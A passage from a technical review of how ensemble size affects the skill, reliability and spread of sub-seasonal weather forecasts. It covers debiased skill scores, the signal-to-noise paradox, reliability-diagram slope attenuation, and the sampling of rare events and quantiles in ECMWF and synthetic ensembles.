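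Another way to remove the penalty is to give climatology the same number of members as the forecast. Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues did this for ECMWF's seasonal forecasts of winter temperature in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts* (2005). They estimated the climatological probabilities from random samples of past weather, each as large as the forecast ensemble, and called the resulting score the debiased RPSS.

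Weigel (2007), in *The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores*, described the correction as adding the ensemble's "intrinsic unreliability" to the reference. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*, showed that the amount to add is simply climatology's ranked probability score (RPS) divided by M:

debiased RPSS = 1 − RPS of forecast/((1 + 1/M) × RPS of climatology)

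A reliable ensemble's score contains the same factor, 1 + 1/M, so the two factors cancel and leave s. For terciles, climatology's expected score is 4/9, so the correction for a five-member ensemble is a fifth of that, or about 0.09. Without it, a five-member ensemble with no signal would have a skill score of −0.20.

Tippett's proof covers any reliable forecast, but he found that the correction can be misleading when the forecast is unreliable. He simulated a million forecasts for each of several cases. For overconfident ensembles, the debiased score was higher than the skill of an unlimited ensemble, and in the most overconfident case it was further from that skill than the uncorrected score was. The more general correction by Ferro and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires only exchangeable members.

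Weigel distinguished the raw RPSS, which measures the actual skill of the forecasts, from the debiased RPSS, which measures the "true" skill of the forecasting system. Like the fair CRPS, the debiased score cannot show the benefit of adding members, but it helps show whether a low raw score comes from too few members or a lack of signal.

Weigel and colleagues (2008) used the debiased score to evaluate ECMWF's monthly forecasts of weekly surface temperature. They combined the operational forecasts from 2006 with 12 years of five-member reforecasts. Over land outside the tropics, skill essentially vanished after 18 days. Some skill remained over parts of the ocean and, to a small degree, over tropical South America and Africa. Because the score already corrected for the small ensemble size, more members would have added little over extratropical land with that model. Weigel and colleagues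 concluded that only averaging over longer periods could significantly improve skill beyond 18 days.

They also expected recalibration to have no effect, because the forecasts were essentially reliable. This applies to the system's underlying skill, but anyone using raw five-member probabilities would still have gained from shrinking them. The model has since improved. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) found generally higher skill over the oceans in ECMWF forecasts from 2017 and 2018, though it warned that skill varies from year to year.

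### How noise weakens the ensemble mean

Forecasters often judge the ensemble mean by its correlation with observations over many forecasts. A simple model shows how ensemble size affects this correlation. In the model, each member's anomaly is a signal that all members share plus noise of its own. With the total variance scaled to 1, the signal has variance ρ, which is the predictable share, and the noise has variance 1 − ρ. In a reliable ensemble, the observation has the same signal and its own independent noise.

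Averaging M members leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by M. The variance of the ensemble mean is therefore

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

The ensemble mean and the observation have only the signal in common, so their covariance is ρ. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, with the observation's equal to 1, gives

correlation = ρ/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

In an unlimited ensemble this becomes √ρ. If 4% of the variance is predictable, the calculated correlations are as follows.

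| Ensemble size M | Correlation with the observation | Share of the ensemble mean's variance that is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.11 | 69% |
| 51 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 101 | 0.18 | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0% |

With 11 members, most of the variation in the ensemble mean from one forecast to the next is noise. If the anomalies follow normal distributions, a ρ of 0.04 corresponds to an s of 0.02 for the CRPS, so the break-even size is 49 members. The 11-member ensemble therefore has a CRPS skill score of −0.07. Its correlation with the observations is still positive because correlation does not penalise forecast anomalies for being too large.

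*Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) explains how the correlation can also be corrected for ensemble size. The variance of the ensemble mean exceeds the signal variance by the noise variance divided by M. Subtracting this excess gives an estimate of the correlation for an infinitely large ensemble, even when the forecasts are unreliable. When the signal is weak and there are few forecasts, the estimated signal variance may be negative or the estimated correlation may exceed 1. Some software replaces such values with the nearest possible ones, but Roberts argues for reporting them because they are evidence that the data are insufficient to measure the signal.

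### Whether such small gains are worth having

Ensembles need many members to forecast weak signals, but there is little skill to gain from doing so. In *Seasonal predictions, probabilistic verifications, and ensemble size*, Kumar, Barnston and Hoerling (2001) studied seasonal forecasts, assuming a perfect model. They found that 10 to 20 members gave nearly all the available skill when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.5. For weaker signals the number needed rose sharply, but forecasting climatology then became almost as good as forecasting the slight departures from it.

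This is a strong argument if the only aim is to improve the average score. But someone who reads a forecast each week also has to decide whether an apparent signal is real. Suppose the true chance of a warm week is the usual 33%. By the binomial formula, an 11-member ensemble will show a chance of 45% or more in 29% of such weeks. With 51 members this happens in 5% of them, and with 101 members in 0.7%. Shrinking would weaken false signals and real ones of the same size alike, while a larger ensemble makes it easier to tell them apart.

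### The signal-to-noise paradox

These calculations assume that the signal is as strong relative to the noise in the model as it is in the real atmosphere. To test this, forecasters leave one member out, average the rest, and see how well the average predicts the missing member. In a reliable ensemble, the average should predict the missing member about as well as it predicts the real weather. If the two differ, the average should predict the missing member better, because both come from the same model.

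Some forecast systems do the opposite: their ensemble mean correlates better with observations than with their own members. This is the signal-to-noise paradox. Researchers measure it with the ratio of predictable components (RPC), which is

correlation with observations/correlation with a left-out member

An RPC well above 1 suggests that the real atmosphere is more predictable than the model's version of it. The first evidence came in 2014 from seasonal and decadal forecasts for the North Atlantic. Knight, Scaife and Maidens (2024) write in *An Extratropical Contribution to the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Seasonal Climate Prediction* that the ensemble-mean signal in seasonal winter forecasts is often too small by a factor of two or more.

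If a model's signal is too weak, averaging away the noise takes more members. Suppose the mean of an unlimited ensemble would have a correlation of 0.3 with observations. In a reliable model, the signal would make up 9% of each member's variance, and 44 members would bring the correlation to within 10% of its limit. With an RPC of 1.5, the signal would make up only 4% of each member's variance, and it would take 103 members to get as close. When the signal is weak, the number of members needed rises roughly with the square of the RPC.

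In the conference talk *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models*, Garfinkel likewise concluded that a "very large ensemble" is needed to extract the signal. More members would not strengthen the signal, so the forecast probabilities would stay too close to climatology. A centre would also have to amplify the ensemble mean, the opposite of the shrinking that a small reliable ensemble needs.

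Nobody has established what causes the signal-to-noise paradox. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, reported on a workshop in Oxford where nearly 40 specialists thought that several model faults probably contribute. These include weak links between the tropics and higher latitudes, poor coupling between air and sea, and storms that do too little to sustain shifts in the jet stream. Grids that are too coarse could cause many of these faults. The report called the evidence for the paradox at sub-seasonal lead times unclear.

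### Evidence from sub-seasonal forecasts

In the paper with the same title as the talk, Garfinkel, Knight and colleagues (2024) looked for the paradox in reforecasts from seven centres, with ensembles of 3 to 33 members. It was absent in weeks 1 and 2. After about day 25, the RPC for high-level winds over the North Atlantic near 60°N rose above 1 in six of the seven models. The RPC for the height of the 500 hPa surface, averaged over weeks 4 to 6, was also above 1 in parts of the North Atlantic in the ECMWF model and four others. They found no sign of the paradox in the stratosphere and only a weak sign in the Southern Hemisphere.

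Garfinkel and colleagues also looked for a physical cause. They grouped the forecasts by whether the jet stream started north or south of its usual position, and followed the difference between the groups. By week 4, the difference over the North Atlantic was too small in every model. The associated disturbance in the stratosphere faded too quickly in most models, and storms did too little to sustain the jet's shift. Models with smaller errors in the effect of storms also had smaller errors in the jet, though this relationship rests on only seven models.

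Roberts and Vitart pointed out that this work gave no uncertainty ranges for its signal-to-noise measures. They tested the IFS version that ECMWF used until June 2023, using two main sets of reforecasts, one with a large ensemble but few start dates and the other with a small ensemble but many start dates.

| | Large ensemble | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 10 |
| Start dates | 80 | 3,120 |
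| Period | 2001–2020 | 1959–2023 |
| Atmospheric grid | about 35 km | about 50 km |
| RPC for the winter NAO, days 16 to 45 | about 1.5 | about 1 |

In the large ensemble, the correlation between the daily NAO forecast and observations rose from about 0.40 on day 20 to 0.46 on day 30. The forecast's correlation with left-out members fell from 0.38 to 0.27 over the same days, as expected when predictability fades. Forecasts do not normally become more accurate at longer lead times, which suggests that the rise was due to chance.

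An algebraic check also pointed to chance. The correlation with observations, the ratio of spread to error, the total variance and the RPC are mathematically linked. For days 23 to 39 and days 41 to 46, the measured values could not all occur together in an unlimited sample, so at least one of them must have contained a large sampling error.

Averaging the NAO over days 16 to 45 reduced this noise and gave stronger evidence of a weak signal. For winter forecasts, the RPC was about 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.9). Making the forecasts reliable would require multiplying the ensemble-mean signal by about 1.8 (interval 1.0 to 2.9). When Roberts and Vitart replaced the observations with a model run, the RPC was at least as high as with the real observations in 3% to 8% of cases, depending on the index and season. The measured values were also mathematically consistent for two of the three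 versions of the NAO index they tried.

In the long record, however, the RPC was about 1 for daily forecasts at all sub-seasonal lead times and for averages over days 16 to 45, in both winter and summer. The coarser grid does not explain the difference, because a 100-member ensemble on that grid gave almost the same results as the original for the same 80 dates. Having only 10 members does not explain it either, because Roberts and Vitart calculated both correlations from ensemble means of the same size, which removes the effect of ensemble size on the ratio of the correlations.

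The number of start dates matters because each one has only a single observed outcome, however many members the ensemble has. Roberts and Vitart simulated perfectly reliable forecasts with a true correlation of 0.2 and 100 members. With 30 start dates, the RPC exceeded 1.5 in 30% to 35% of trials. With 300, it did so in about 5%. They also found that the usual method of calculating confidence intervals makes them too narrow when there are few start dates, so the interval of 1.1 to 1.9 may overstate the evidence.

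The paradox may also appear in some periods and not others. Weisheimer and colleagues described 110 years of seasonal reforecasts in which parts of the North Atlantic had an RPC above 1 late in the twentieth century but not in the middle of it. A few unusual winters accounted for most of the effect. The IFS signal may therefore have been too weak in 2001–2020 even though its average strength over 65 years looks about right. A permanent fault in the model should have appeared in both datasets.

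The seven models in Garfinkel's study provide weaker evidence for the paradox than seven independent tests would, because their reforecasts cover overlapping years and many of the same observed winters appear in each comparison. If the Atlantic weather in those winters happened to follow the predictable signal unusually closely, the RPC would be too high in all seven models.

Very small ensembles can also raise the RPC. Roberts notes that the RPC comes out too high if the correlation with observations uses all the members while the correlation with a left-out member uses one fewer, as the formulas in Garfinkel's paper imply. For a reliable model with ρ = 0.04, the calculated excess is about 20% with 3 members and 3% with 11. The excess could matter for the three-member Korean ensemble, but it is too small to explain a high RPC in ECMWF's 11-member reforecasts.

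The evidence that the models lose jet-stream shifts too quickly is harder to dismiss, because it identifies a specific fault. But such a fault does not necessarily produce the paradox. In Roberts and Vitart's forecasts, the response to the MJO differed most from observations for the Pacific–North American pattern, a counterpart of the NAO, yet the RPC for that pattern was about 1. They recommend testing any correction on forecasts not used to estimate it. If the winter signal is too weak, amplifying the ensemble mean should improve the scores of new real-time forecasts.

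## What ensemble size does to reliability

Forecasters can test an ensemble's reliability by comparing averages over many forecasts, such as the average spread and the average error. Spaeth and Roberts call an ensemble that passes such tests "marginally reliable". Forecasters can also test conditional reliability by sorting the forecasts, for example by the probability issued, and checking each group separately. Ensemble size has a small, exactly known effect on the averages but a much larger effect on the sorted groups, where a perfect forecast system with ten members can look badly overconfident.

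### Comparing spread with error

Let σ² be the variance of the distribution that the members and the observation share in a reliable ensemble. The observation's squared distance from the true mean of the distribution is σ² on average, and for the average of M independent members it is σ²/M. The two deviations are independent, so

expected squared error of the ensemble mean = σ²(1 + 1/M)

The measured spread comes out slightly too small, because the members lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. If forecasters calculate the variance by dividing by M, its expected value is σ²(M − 1)/M. Dividing one expression by the other and taking the square root gives the spread-error test, in which both quantities are root-mean-square values over many forecasts:

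error of the ensemble mean = √((M + 1)/(M − 1)) × spread

The factor is about 1.10 for 11 members, 1.02 for 51 and 1.01 for 101. Without it, a reliable 11-member ensemble would seem to have 9% too little spread. Forecasters who calculate the variance by dividing by M − 1 need the factor √((M + 1)/M) instead. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) use this version in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* and note that it requires only that the members and the truth be exchangeable, not that they be independent.

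How the forecaster calculates anomalies can matter more than the correction for ensemble size. In *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024), this choice changes the ratio of spread to error from five years of reforecasts by up to 12% either way.

Adding members makes the estimate of an ensemble's spread more precise but does not correct a spread that is wrong. Suppose the true distribution has a standard deviation of 1°C, but the members come from one with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.8°C. After the correction for ensemble size, the calculated spread is 81% of the error with 11 members and 80% with either 51 or 101.

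An ensemble can also pass the spread-error test without being reliable, because the test combines several conditions and a fault in one can cancel a fault in another. Dirkson and Buehner list three conditions that the members must meet, apart from finer details of their distribution. Over many forecasts, the members must have the same mean and variance as the real weather, and two members must correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the real weather.

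For example, suppose real anomalies have a variance of 1 and each member's anomalies have a variance of 1.44. Suppose also that any two members have a correlation of 0.57, and that each member has a correlation of 0.50 with the real weather. The spread and the error of a very large ensemble are then both 0.79, so the ensemble passes the test. Yet the forecast anomalies are too large, and multiplying each ensemble-mean anomaly by 0.73 would reduce the mean squared error by about a tenth. Adding members would not reveal the problem, because the ensemble size cancels out of the comparison.

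Dirkson and Buehner found that the rank histogram, another common test, can miss the same kind of fault. The histogram shows how often the observation falls in each position among the ordered members, and should be flat for a reliable ensemble. They warn that a centre that adjusts its ensemble only to pass these tests can make its forecasts worse, and recommend checking the mean, the variance and the correlations separately.

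### Why a perfect system can look overconfident

Suppose the true chance of a warm week is 20% in half of all weeks and 40% in the other half, and a perfect model with ten members forecasts every week. Most of the weeks with a forecast of 50% have a true chance of 40%, and five members happened to come out warm instead of the expected four. A few have a true chance of 20%, and for these the expected number was two. By the binomial formula, only 38% of the weeks with a forecast of 50% will turn out warm. Among the weeks with a forecast of 10%, 23% will.

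A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability, and forecasters usually expect a reliable system to follow the diagonal. In this example the model is perfect and the average forecast is exactly right, at 30%, but the points follow a flatter line because high probabilities are too high and low ones too low. Forecasters normally take this pattern as a sign of overconfidence.

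The flattening comes from sorting the weeks by forecast probabilities that contain sampling error. The high group gets more of the weeks in which that error raised the forecast, and the low group more of those in which it lowered it, so the errors no longer average to zero within each group. If the forecaster could sort the weeks by their true probabilities, the errors would average out and the points would lie on the diagonal.

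This is slope attenuation. For a line fitted to all the forecasts of a reliable system,

slope = 1 − (noise variance)/(variance of the estimate)

The estimate here is the issued probability, because that is what the forecaster sorts by. In the example, the true chance has a variance of 0.01 and the noise with ten members has a variance of 0.02, so the issued probabilities have a variance of 0.03. The slope is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.03, or 0.33. It would be 0.71 with 50 members and 0.83 with 100.

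A real forecaster does not know the true chances, but Spaeth and Roberts show how to estimate the noise from the forecasts alone. For a single forecast with an issued probability p, the estimated noise variance is

p(1 − p)/(M − 1)

The forecaster averages this over all the forecasts. The divisor is M − 1 because p(1 − p) is slightly too small on average when p comes from a finite ensemble. The forecaster can therefore calculate the expected slope from the forecasts alone and compare it with the observed slope. If the two agree, the flat line is not evidence of a fault in the model.

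For a reliable ensemble, the expected slope is also the best weight for shrinking a probability towards climatology. The flattening is therefore a real property of the issued probabilities. When a small ensemble gives an event a 50% chance, the event happens, on average, at a rate closer to its climatological frequency.

### Where the idea came from

In the 2001 paper that gave the 1 + 1/M law, Richardson showed that a small ensemble tilts the reliability diagram clockwise even when the underlying probabilities are perfect. He concluded that an ensemble of "ten or so members" should not be expected to give reliable probabilities, and warned against comparing systems of different sizes without allowing for this effect. According to Spaeth and Roberts, Richardson's calculation gives the whole reliability curve but requires the forecaster to specify a beta distribution for how the true probabilities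 vary from case to case. Their formula does not need this assumption, but it gives only the slope.

According to Spaeth and Roberts, *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner, 2026) shows that the same thing happens when forecasters sort by spread. Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues had found it earlier, in *Investigation of the linear variance calibration using an idealized stochastic ensemble*, by generating 100,000 forecasts from distributions they specified. With 20 members, perfect ensembles gave slopes of 0.71 and 0.72 instead of 1, and reaching 1 took more than 200 members. In the journal version, *Investigation of ensemble variance as a measure of true forecast variance* (2011), they concluded that even perfect ensembles need calibration if they have fewer than several hundred members.

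### Tests with synthetic forecasts

Spaeth and Roberts combined the effects of ensemble size on the ensemble mean, spread and probabilities in one framework. In each of 200,000 synthetic cases, they drew the members and the observation from the same normal distribution, whose mean and variance differed from case to case. They tested ensembles of 11 to 250 members.

All three kinds of plot became flatter as the ensemble shrank, and their slopes closely matched the formulas. The table gives the slopes calculated from the formulas for the main set-up, in which the true mean varied with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with a typical spread of 1, and the true variance varied by about a quarter of its average.

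| Ensemble size M | Sorted by ensemble mean | Sorted by ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The slopes depend on the signal as well as on M. When Spaeth and Roberts made the true means and variances differ more between cases, the same sampling noise mattered less and the 11-member slopes rose. When they reduced the number of cases to 1,000, the slopes did not flatten any further on average, but those calculated from observations became much noisier. Real tests for one place and season often have far fewer cases.

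### ECMWF's temperature forecasts for week 4

Spaeth and Roberts then applied the method to ECMWF reforecasts of weekly average temperature in week 4, using 1,220 start dates from January to April in 2005–2024. For each start date, they used the 10 perturbed members, without the control, to calculate the probability that the week's average temperature would fall in the middle or warmest third of the climatology.

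On an ordinary reliability diagram, the slope was 0.592 for the warmest third and 0.128 for the middle third. A perfectly reliable system with ten members would be expected to produce slopes of 0.586 and 0.128, so sampling noise was enough to explain the low values. Without that comparison, a slope of 0.128 would normally suggest that forecasts of near-normal temperatures were almost worthless.

The middle third has a lower slope because its true probability changes less. If a normal distribution shifts towards warmth by 0.3 standard deviations, the chance of the warmest third rises from 33% to 45%, but the chance of the middle third falls only to 32%. The sampling noise is about the same for both, so it makes up a larger share of the variation in the middle third's forecast probability. The lower slope does not mean the model handles normal weather badly. In a synthetic example where only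 the spread changed from case to case, the middle third had the steepest slope.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the slope for larger ensembles. The signal variance stays the same while the noise variance falls as 1/M, so slope/(1 − slope) grows in proportion to M. The last two rows of the table are calculated this way, assuming that the larger ensembles contain the same signal as the reforecasts.

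| | Middle third | Warmest third |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, observed | 0.128 | 0.592 |
| 10 members, expected | 0.128 | 0.586 |
| 50 members, calculated | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 100 members, calculated | 0.59 | 0.93 |

Doubling the ensemble from 50 to 100 members makes little difference to forecasts of the warmest third, which already have a fairly steep slope, but a substantial difference to forecasts of the middle third. Some of the warmest third's slope may come from the warming climate rather than the starting states, because a trend over 20 years also makes the true probabilities vary.

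### Ten members compared with a hundred

Spaeth and Roberts also had 100-member reforecasts, which let them compare ensemble sizes directly. They calculated probabilities for the middle third of week-4 temperatures from all 100 members and from a subset of 10.

| | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Issued probabilities (90% of forecasts) | 10–60% | 19–41% |
| Observed frequencies they distinguish | 27–34% | 23–36% |
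| Slope of the reliability diagram | 0.11 | about 0.70 |

The ten-member forecasts are less informative than they look. Their probabilities of normal temperatures range from 10% to 60%, but normal temperatures followed about 27% of the time at the low end and about 34% at the high end. With 100 members, the issued probabilities cover a range less than half as wide, but the observed frequencies differ by 13 percentage points instead of 7.

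Nearly all the variation in the ten-member forecasts could have come from chance. If the true probability were 33% every week, the binomial formula would give the same range of 10% to 60% for the middle 90% of ten-member forecasts. For 100 members, it would give about 26% to 41%. The actual 100-member forecasts went down to 19%, so some of their variation reflected weeks in which normal temperatures really were less likely. This fits with the fact that a strong shift towards either warmth or cold takes probability away from the middle third.

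The 100-member set has only 20 start dates, 1 February of each year from 2001 to 2020, so its exact figures are less certain than those from the set with 1,220 dates. Its slope of 0.70 is somewhat higher than the 0.59 calculated from the 1,220 dates, but 20 dates are too few to show whether that difference is real. The improvement with ensemble size is much larger than this difference and agrees with the theory and the synthetic tests.

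### Whether changes in spread mean anything

Users should also be able to judge from the ensemble's spread when a forecast is more trustworthy than usual, but measuring spread accurately takes many members. For a normal distribution, the typical sampling error of the variance of an M-member ensemble is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true variance, which is 47% for 10 members, 20% for 50 and 14% for 100. If the true variance differs by only a quarter from one forecast to another, most of the differences in a ten-member ensemble's variance will be noise.

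Rupp and colleagues studied this in ECMWF's real-time winter forecasts from late 2015 to early 2025. They used the height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface, which lies near sea level, on each forecast day from 14 to 46. They split the larger ensembles into smaller ones, which gave 2,840 forecasts with 10 members, 568 with 50 and 181 with 100. They then sorted the daily forecasts by ensemble variance and measured how steeply the squared error rose with that variance.

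With 10 members, the slope was close to zero over almost the whole Northern Hemisphere. With 50, it exceeded 0.6 in northern Europe and was higher in several other regions. Many of those regions improved further with 100 members. Some 100-member slopes were above 1 or below zero, probably because there were so few forecasts. At a point in eastern Canada, the slope stayed near zero at every ensemble size.

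The difference between the two places comes mainly from the atmosphere. In northern Europe, the average spread varies a lot from one forecast to the next. Breakdowns of the stratospheric polar vortex, for example, can make storms less frequent and reduce the spread for weeks. In eastern Canada, the spread hardly changes, so there is little variation for an ensemble to detect. Rupp and colleagues concluded that still larger ensembles would use more computing power there without giving useful information about how the uncertainty varies. A larger ensemble could still improve the forecast probabilities.

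Part of the good result for northern Europe comes from the seasonal cycle. When Rupp and colleagues removed it, the slope at their example point fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Spaeth and Roberts similarly warn against pooling different seasons or regions in one plot. Pooling makes the true spread vary more, which raises the slope, but a user could have learned much of that variation from climatology. They recommend calculating the slope for each place and season and then averaging.

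To separate sampling noise from model errors, Rupp and colleagues treated one ensemble member as the observation. The slope averaged over the hemisphere was 0.395 in this perfect-model test and 0.391 against real weather, so sampling caused nearly all the average flattening with 50 members. The slope varied more between regions against real weather, which suggests that model errors raise it in some places and lower it in others.

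Spaeth and Roberts reached a similar conclusion for week-4 temperature with their ten-member reforecasts. Their expected slopes matched those from a perfect-model test almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two maps. When they used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, as the observations, the slope differed significantly from the expected one over only about 15% of the area. At the 95% confidence level, chance alone would produce differences over about 5% on average, so the model may have real faults in some places. Agreement over the other 85% is weak evidence that the model is sound there, because a small ensemble flattens the slopes of good and bad systems alike and makes them harder to tell apart.

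Kolczynski and colleagues showed in experiments that a small ensemble can hide a lack of spread. They simulated an ensemble with only a third of the right variance, for which the slope should be 3. With 20 members, the slope was 2.15. Their formula gives about 1.0 for five members, so a five-member ensemble with far too little spread would look perfect on this plot. The spread-error test on averages would reveal the problem, which is a good reason to use both tests.

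Even in a perfect system, a forecast with a small spread can turn out badly wrong, because each forecast has only one outcome. For this reason, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) argued in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that spread and error need not be highly correlated. They expected spread to be most useful when it is extreme, but in a small ensemble, sampling noise contributes heavily to the extreme values.

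Averaging over time can partly make up for having few members. At the points Rupp and colleagues examined in northern Europe and eastern Canada, day-to-day changes in spread shrank roughly as 1/M, where M is the number of members, as sampling noise would. Averaging the spread over days 14 to 46 removed much of this noise, and even ten-member ensembles could then do better than the daily values from larger ones. The averages no longer show which days are more predictable, but the daily differences at this range were mostly noise.

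### What "reliable" can mean for a user

Richardson uses the word "reliable" differently from Spaeth and Roberts. He meant the probabilities that users receive when he wrote that ten or so members should not be expected to give reliable ones. Spaeth and Roberts use the word only for the forecast system, so by their definition a ten-member system can be perfectly reliable even though its 60% forecasts do not come true 60% of the time.

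Users need probabilities that match what happens. A centre with a reliable system can provide them by shrinking each probability towards climatology, using the slope for its ensemble size as the weight. With the calculated slopes for 100 members, a week-4 forecast of 45% becomes 44% for the warmest third and 40% for the middle third. With the ten-member slopes, it becomes 40% and 35%, respectively. A centre can shrink the ensemble variance towards its long-term average in the same way. Rupp and colleagues describe their version as scaling by the inverse of the slope, but the formula has to multiply by the slope to pull unreliable values towards the average, as they intend.

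Corrected ten-member forecasts would mostly give the middle third a probability between 27% and 34%, so users would have little reason to act differently from one week to the next.

The slope also has to match the size of the ensemble that produced the forecast. ECMWF's reforecasts have 11 members and its real-time forecasts have 101, so a slope taken directly from the reforecasts would shrink the real-time probabilities too much. For the middle third, it would turn a 100-member forecast of 45% into 35% instead of 40%, losing most of the signal that the extra members revealed.

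## Rare events and the tails of the forecast distribution

Dozens of ensemble members may produce a common outcome such as a warm week. Many users worry more about a flood, a damaging heatwave or a tropical cyclone, which may have only a few per cent chance of occurring in any given week. Even in a 101-member ensemble, only a handful of members typically show such an event, so the forecast probability depends on a very small count.

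Suppose the true chance of an event is 2%. Each member has a 98% chance of not producing it, so the chance that none of M independent members produces it is

0.98ᴹ

When an event has a 2% chance of occurring in a given week, a 51-member ensemble gives it a probability of zero in 36% of such weeks, compared with 13% for a 101-member ensemble. In another 27% of such weeks, two or more of the 51 members produce the event, so its forecast probability is about double the true chance or higher. The table gives calculated figures for several true chances.

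| True chance | Standard error, 51 members (points) | Standard error, 101 members (points) | No member has the event, 51 members | No member has the event, 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 | 4.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 60% | 36% |

As an event gets rarer, the standard error of its forecast probability shrinks, but it grows relative to that probability. With 51 members, the standard error is about a sixth of the probability for an event with a 40% chance, two fifths for a 10% chance and equal to it for a 2% chance. For rare events, the relative error is roughly 1/√(pM), where pM is the expected number of members with the event. Estimating a 2% chance with the same relative precision that 51 members give for a 40% chance would take nearly 1,700 members.

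### The quantile score

A forecast of the tail can also be a value, such as the temperature that the week has only a 2% chance of exceeding. This is the 98th percentile, or the quantile at level α = 0.98. In his 2017 talk, Leutbecher evaluated such forecasts with the quantile score. For a forecast quantile q and an observation y, it is

2α(y − q) if y is above q

2(1 − α)(q − y) if y is below q

Suppose the forecast 98th percentile is an anomaly of 5°C. An observed anomaly of 6°C gives a score of 1.96, and one of 4°C gives 0.04. Lower scores are better, so an observation above the forecast percentile carries 49 times the penalty of one equally far below it. The observation should exceed the true 98th percentile only once in 50 cases, and this rarity offsets the larger penalty, so forecasting the true percentile gives the best average score.

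Leutbecher simulated ensembles of 20 to 1,000 members drawn from a normal distribution. For the 98th percentile, a 50-member ensemble scored 7% worse than an unlimited ensemble, and a 200-member ensemble scored 2% worse. On the CRPS, ensembles of the same sizes scored only 2% and 0.5% worse.

The larger penalty comes from the scarcity of members in the tail. Tempest, Craig and Brehmer (2023), in *Convergence of forecast distributions in a 100,000-member idealised convective-scale ensemble*, give the standard formula for the typical sampling error of a quantile in a large ensemble:

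√(α(1 − α)/M)/f(q)

Here f(q) is the probability density at the quantile, which is high where members lie close together and low where they are sparse. An error in the quantile raises the average quantile score by about f(q) times the error squared, so the penalty for having only M members is

α(1 − α)/(M × f(q))

The table applies these two formulas to a normal distribution.

| Quantile | Typical error, 51 members (standard deviations) | Typical error, 101 members (standard deviations) | Score penalty, 51 members | Score penalty, 101 members |
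|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 90th percentile | 0.24 | 0.17 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 95th percentile | 0.30 | 0.21 | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 98th percentile | 0.40 | 0.29 | 8.2% | 4.1% |

The approximation slightly overstates the penalty for small ensembles. For the 98th percentile with 50 members, it gives 8.4%, where the simulation gave 7%. Going from 51 to 101 members therefore improves the score for the 98th percentile by perhaps 3% to 4%, compared with about 1% for the CRPS. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (Fahad and Singh, 2026) found a similar contrast in machine-generated weekly forecasts. The CRPS levelled off by 20 to 30 members, while the score for the 95th percentile kept improving as the ensemble approached 90 members.

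### When the square-root law sets in

The quantile formula assumes that the ensemble is large enough for the sampling error to shrink as 1/√M. In *Distributions and convergence of forecast variables in a 1,000-member convection-permitting ensemble*, Craig, Puh and colleagues (2022) tested how large the ensemble must be for this to hold. They used 14-hour forecasts of showers and thunderstorms over Germany on a 3 km grid. For each smaller ensemble size, they drew 10,000 random samples from the 1,000 members and measured how widely the results varied.

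The scatter of the ensemble mean followed the square-root law with fewer than 10 members, while the scatter of the standard deviation needed up to about 100 members to do so. For the 95th percentile at a single grid point, the law was not clearly visible even with 1,000 members. Small samples also tended to underestimate the 95th percentile. More than half of the samples with 40 or fewer members contained no rain heavier than 5 mm an hour.

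Tempest and colleagues then looked for the law in a much larger ensemble. They used a one-dimensional model of clouds whose only variables were wind, rain and the height of a fluid layer. The model needed so little computing power that they could run it 100,000 times. With enough members, the law held for percentiles from the 1st to the 99th. For the 95th percentile of wind, samples of 50 or 100 members gave inconsistent rates of improvement, and the law appeared only in samples of 500 or more. For the 99.9th percentile, it was unclear whether even 100,000 members were enough.

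The percentiles of fluid height were most uncertain in the gap between its two common ranges, one with cloud and one without, rather than at the extremes. Few members fell in that gap, so the density f(q) was low there, as it is in a tail.

In ensembles too small for the law to hold, extra members still help, but a centre cannot reliably predict by how much. The minimum sizes found in the two studies apply only partly to sub-seasonal forecasts. Both studies covered a day or less of small-scale weather, and Craig and colleagues presented detailed results for a single forecast, after checking that two other days behaved similarly. A weekly average combines many hours of weather, which usually brings its distribution closer to normal. In the German forecasts, the distribution of humidity became nearly symmetrical when humidity was averaged over areas 285 km wide. The law may therefore hold at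 smaller ensemble sizes for weekly temperature than for an hour's weather at one point.

However, weekly rainfall in a dry region can still be very skewed. Craig and colleagues also warn that longer forecasts over larger areas allow a wider range of events and might need larger ensembles. The dependence on f(q) applies at any lead time, but the figures of 100 and 500 members are only rough guides for week 3.

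### Why the threshold-weighted CRPS hardly changes

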